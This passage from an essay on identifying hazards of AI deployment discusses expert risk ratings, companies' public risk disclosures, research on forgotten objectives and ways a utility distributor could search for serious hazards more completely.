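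| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with mitigations | Developers' frameworks | Large companies' public documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | Tracked | Almost absent |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Not tracked | Almost absent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | Tracked | Among the five most common |
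| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | Not tracked | Almost absent |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% | Not tracked, though some cover manipulation | Not among the five most common |

Of the five, the developers' short lists include the two with the highest estimated chances of catastrophe, so the experts' ranking partly supports the developers' choice. The lists omit competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power. A developer can fairly reply that these aren't properties of a model, so it can't test a model for them or set a threshold. But it could still look for hazards under these headings, for example by asking which safety tests its staff would shorten if a rival released a better model next week.

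The last column comes from *Unmitigated?*, in which Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) coded public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies against the same 24 risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy and the devaluation of human creativity made up over half of all acknowledgements. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals.

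A company may have identified a risk and kept it out of its public documents, perhaps on a lawyer's advice. The sample also includes only publicly traded companies, so several frontier developers are missing. Still, the pattern is informative. Companies mentioned a risk more often if experts judged their sector vulnerable to it, but not more often if experts judged companies in their role responsible for addressing it. They may be looking harder for risks to themselves than for harm they could do to others. If the distributor did the same, it would list the theft of its customer database well before a loss of power at a care home.

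A severity ranking for the whole world can also mislead someone assessing a single system. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when the experts named their three greatest concerns. A distributor that examined only the five risks in the table would skip overreliance, the heading most likely to remind it of the crew that trusts a work order and doesn't test the line.

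### Whether people forget what matters

A short list made from memory may leave out important hazards as well as trivial ones. The best evidence for this comes from research on objectives, the things a person wants from a decision. Hazards are closely related to objectives, since an STPA team starts by naming the losses it wants to prevent, and anyone who forgets that customers value their privacy will probably overlook threats to it.

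In *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), MBA students who were choosing a summer internship had a week to think about what they wanted from it. They then saw a master list of 29 possible objectives and ticked those that mattered to them. On average, they had thought of 6.8 of the ticked objectives themselves and recognised another 7.9 only when they saw the list. About five days later, they rated each objective's importance from 1 to 9. Those they had thought of averaged 7.4, and those they had missed averaged 6.8.

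Multiplying the number of objectives by their importance ratings gives about 50 points for those the students had listed and 54 for those they had missed. The students had therefore missed 54% of their objectives by number and 52% by importance, so weighting barely changes the share they missed.

In two similar studies about choosing a business school, 10% and 35% of participants failed to list the objective they later ranked first, and over 70% in each study missed at least one of their top five. Experienced people did no better in a real company. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each on the aims of a new software business at Seagate, a disk drive maker. Their combined list had 39 objectives, which they agreed represented what the company wanted, but the average executive had mentioned only 36% of them.

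Bond and colleagues tested whether students would rate an objective as important just because it was on a list. They added one that no student had mentioned, about mentoring other employees, and it scored only 2.9, so the students were not approving everything they saw. The nine-point scale is a bigger limitation. The accident on List A has an expected loss 50 times that of the minor hazards beside it, a difference the scale cannot express. The experiments show that people forget important objectives about as readily as less important ones, but not how often they forget one that outweighs all the others.

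The experiments also didn't test whether people with fuller lists made better decisions. The crew is no safer if the distributor's managers read about late line updates but still don't print the age of the data on work orders. Researchers comparing methods of hazard identification should record what participants decide as well as what they find, as Keil, Li and colleagues (2008) did in *The influence of checklists and roles on software practitioner risk perception and decision-making*.

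On building sites, the types of hazard that workers miss most often aren't necessarily the most dangerous to miss. At the recognition rates that Uddin and colleagues found, a worker facing every hazard in their photographs would miss about 18 of the 46 gravity hazards and nearly all five radiation hazards. Falls kill more American construction workers than any other kind of accident, so the missed gravity hazards could well matter more than the missed radiation hazards. A trainer who looked only at recognition rates would focus on radiation. To choose well, the trainer also needs to know how many hazards of each type the site has and how badly they injure people.

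### Second attempts and numerical targets

People add to a list surprisingly well when they are told it is incomplete and asked for a specific number of additions. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked 295 MBA students to list their objectives for an internship and then to try again. One group only reviewed its list. The researchers told the other groups that people usually list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first.

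| Second request | Objectives added, on average |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add any that are missing | 0.55 |
| Warning, then add any | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any under four categories | 3.56 |

The students rated the added objectives about as important as their first ones, with averages of 7.23 and 7.28. This is encouraging because a target could easily have led them to add trivial objectives just to reach it. However, the warning also included the claim that missed objectives are as important as listed ones, which may have influenced the ratings.

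The results for categories are less favourable to taxonomies. Providing categories on the second attempt did not add reliably more than the warning alone. In another experiment, with 158 students, those given categories from the start wrote 12.7 objectives on average, compared with 9.2 for those given no help, but both groups later recognised an average of 7.9 objectives that they had missed. The categories made the lists longer and more specific but no more complete. Students given four examples instead missed 10.8, which is another reason not to show a team sample hazards until it has made its own list.

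Some of the benefit attributed to a taxonomy of AI hazards could therefore come from making people look a second time. A fair trial would also give the comparison group a second attempt, with the same warning and the same target. The distributor can start asking for second attempts immediately. If a dispatcher lists eight hazards, the facilitator can explain that people usually miss about half and ask for eight more.

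### Aiming the search at serious harm

A team can look for serious hazards by working backward from the worst outcomes, as Meta does in its framework and STPA teams do with losses. The distributor might start with a worker's death, a hospital without power and a week-long regional blackout, then trace every way the agent could contribute to each. Because people leave out about half of what they care about when listing it, each team member should write down the worst outcomes alone before the group combines the lists.

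The method also works only if the tracing is done properly. The South Korean company Naver starts from two grave outcomes, the severe disempowerment of humanity and misuse such as biochemical weapons. Stelling and colleagues gave Naver's framework 25% for covering known risks because it omits nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and automated AI research, and does not divide loss of control into specific risks.

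A team can also rank its hazards before elaborating them. Suppose the distributor has listed 60 hazards, one line each. Writing full scenarios for all of them, at half an hour each, would take 30 hours. Judging how bad each could plausibly get, at two minutes each, would take two hours, and writing full scenarios for the worst 12 would take another six. The team should rank by severity alone at this stage, leave likelihood for the later analysis, and keep any hazard that even one person rates as very severe.

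Unfamiliar headings need a minimum amount of time, because people tend to stay with the topics they know. When Bond and colleagues sorted the objectives from one of their 2008 studies into four categories, participants had listed 2.6 in their fullest category and 0.6 in their emptiest. The researchers calculated that the figures would have been 1.8 and 1.4 if the categories had made no difference. Chance explains part of this gap, because they ranked each person's categories by how full they were. But participants in a separate survey also reported this tendency, with about half of the 78 who explained why they had missed objectives saying they had thought too narrowly.

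Spending ten minutes on each of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains would take four hours. The distributor should give extra time to matters outside its control, such as the supplier's servers and the phone network. When panels of experienced software managers in Finland, Hong Kong and the United States ranked the risks to their projects, many of the risks they considered most serious were outside their direct control. A tool that directs attention should also be used carefully with beginners. In research on IT projects, such a tool helped people with little expertise the most, but it also led them to overlook some risks.

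### Breadth against depth

Listing more hazards is valuable because nobody can reliably predict which one will do the most harm. Suppose one hazard out of 60 accounts for most of the danger, but nobody can identify it beforehand. Listing 40 hazards at random instead of 20 raises the chance of including it from 1 in 3 to 2 in 3, and writing down the extra 20 takes well under an hour. Narrowing the list early is least reliable for AI harms without precedent, because experts disagree so much about their severity.

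The case for depth is that a hazard's severity often becomes clear only after someone has worked out what it leads to. "Line status reaches the database forty minutes late" sounds like a minor IT problem, and would probably come near the bottom of a quick ranking unless someone traced its effects to the crew on the pole. A team could therefore list this hazard and still fail to prevent the accident. Broad categories can also combine hazards that need entirely different safeguards. The Delphi study's "weapons and cyberattacks", for example, includes both a government's autonomous weapons programme and one person misusing a commercial chatbot. Saeri and colleagues kept the category broad because finer ones would have overburdened the experts.

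The argument for depth is right about the late database, but it doesn't justify a short search. It shows that every entry on a broad list needs a brief trace to the worst harm it could plausibly cause. The ranking exercise allows two minutes for this, and a line worker in the room could trace the late update to the live conductor in much less time. The full scenarios, tests and safeguards can then go to the few hazards that look worst.

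How a team should divide its remaining time depends on what it has already done. Frontier developers have spent years studying a few catastrophes in depth, but their frameworks don't describe any search for new kinds. Another week on biological weapons may slightly improve a good test, while a first serious week on unfamiliar headings could reveal a hazard that has no test. The distributor's three colleagues, by contrast, already have a list of four hazards but have never traced any of them to the person who gets hurt. They should spend their next afternoon with a line worker, tracing those hazards and adding any others the worker sees along the way.
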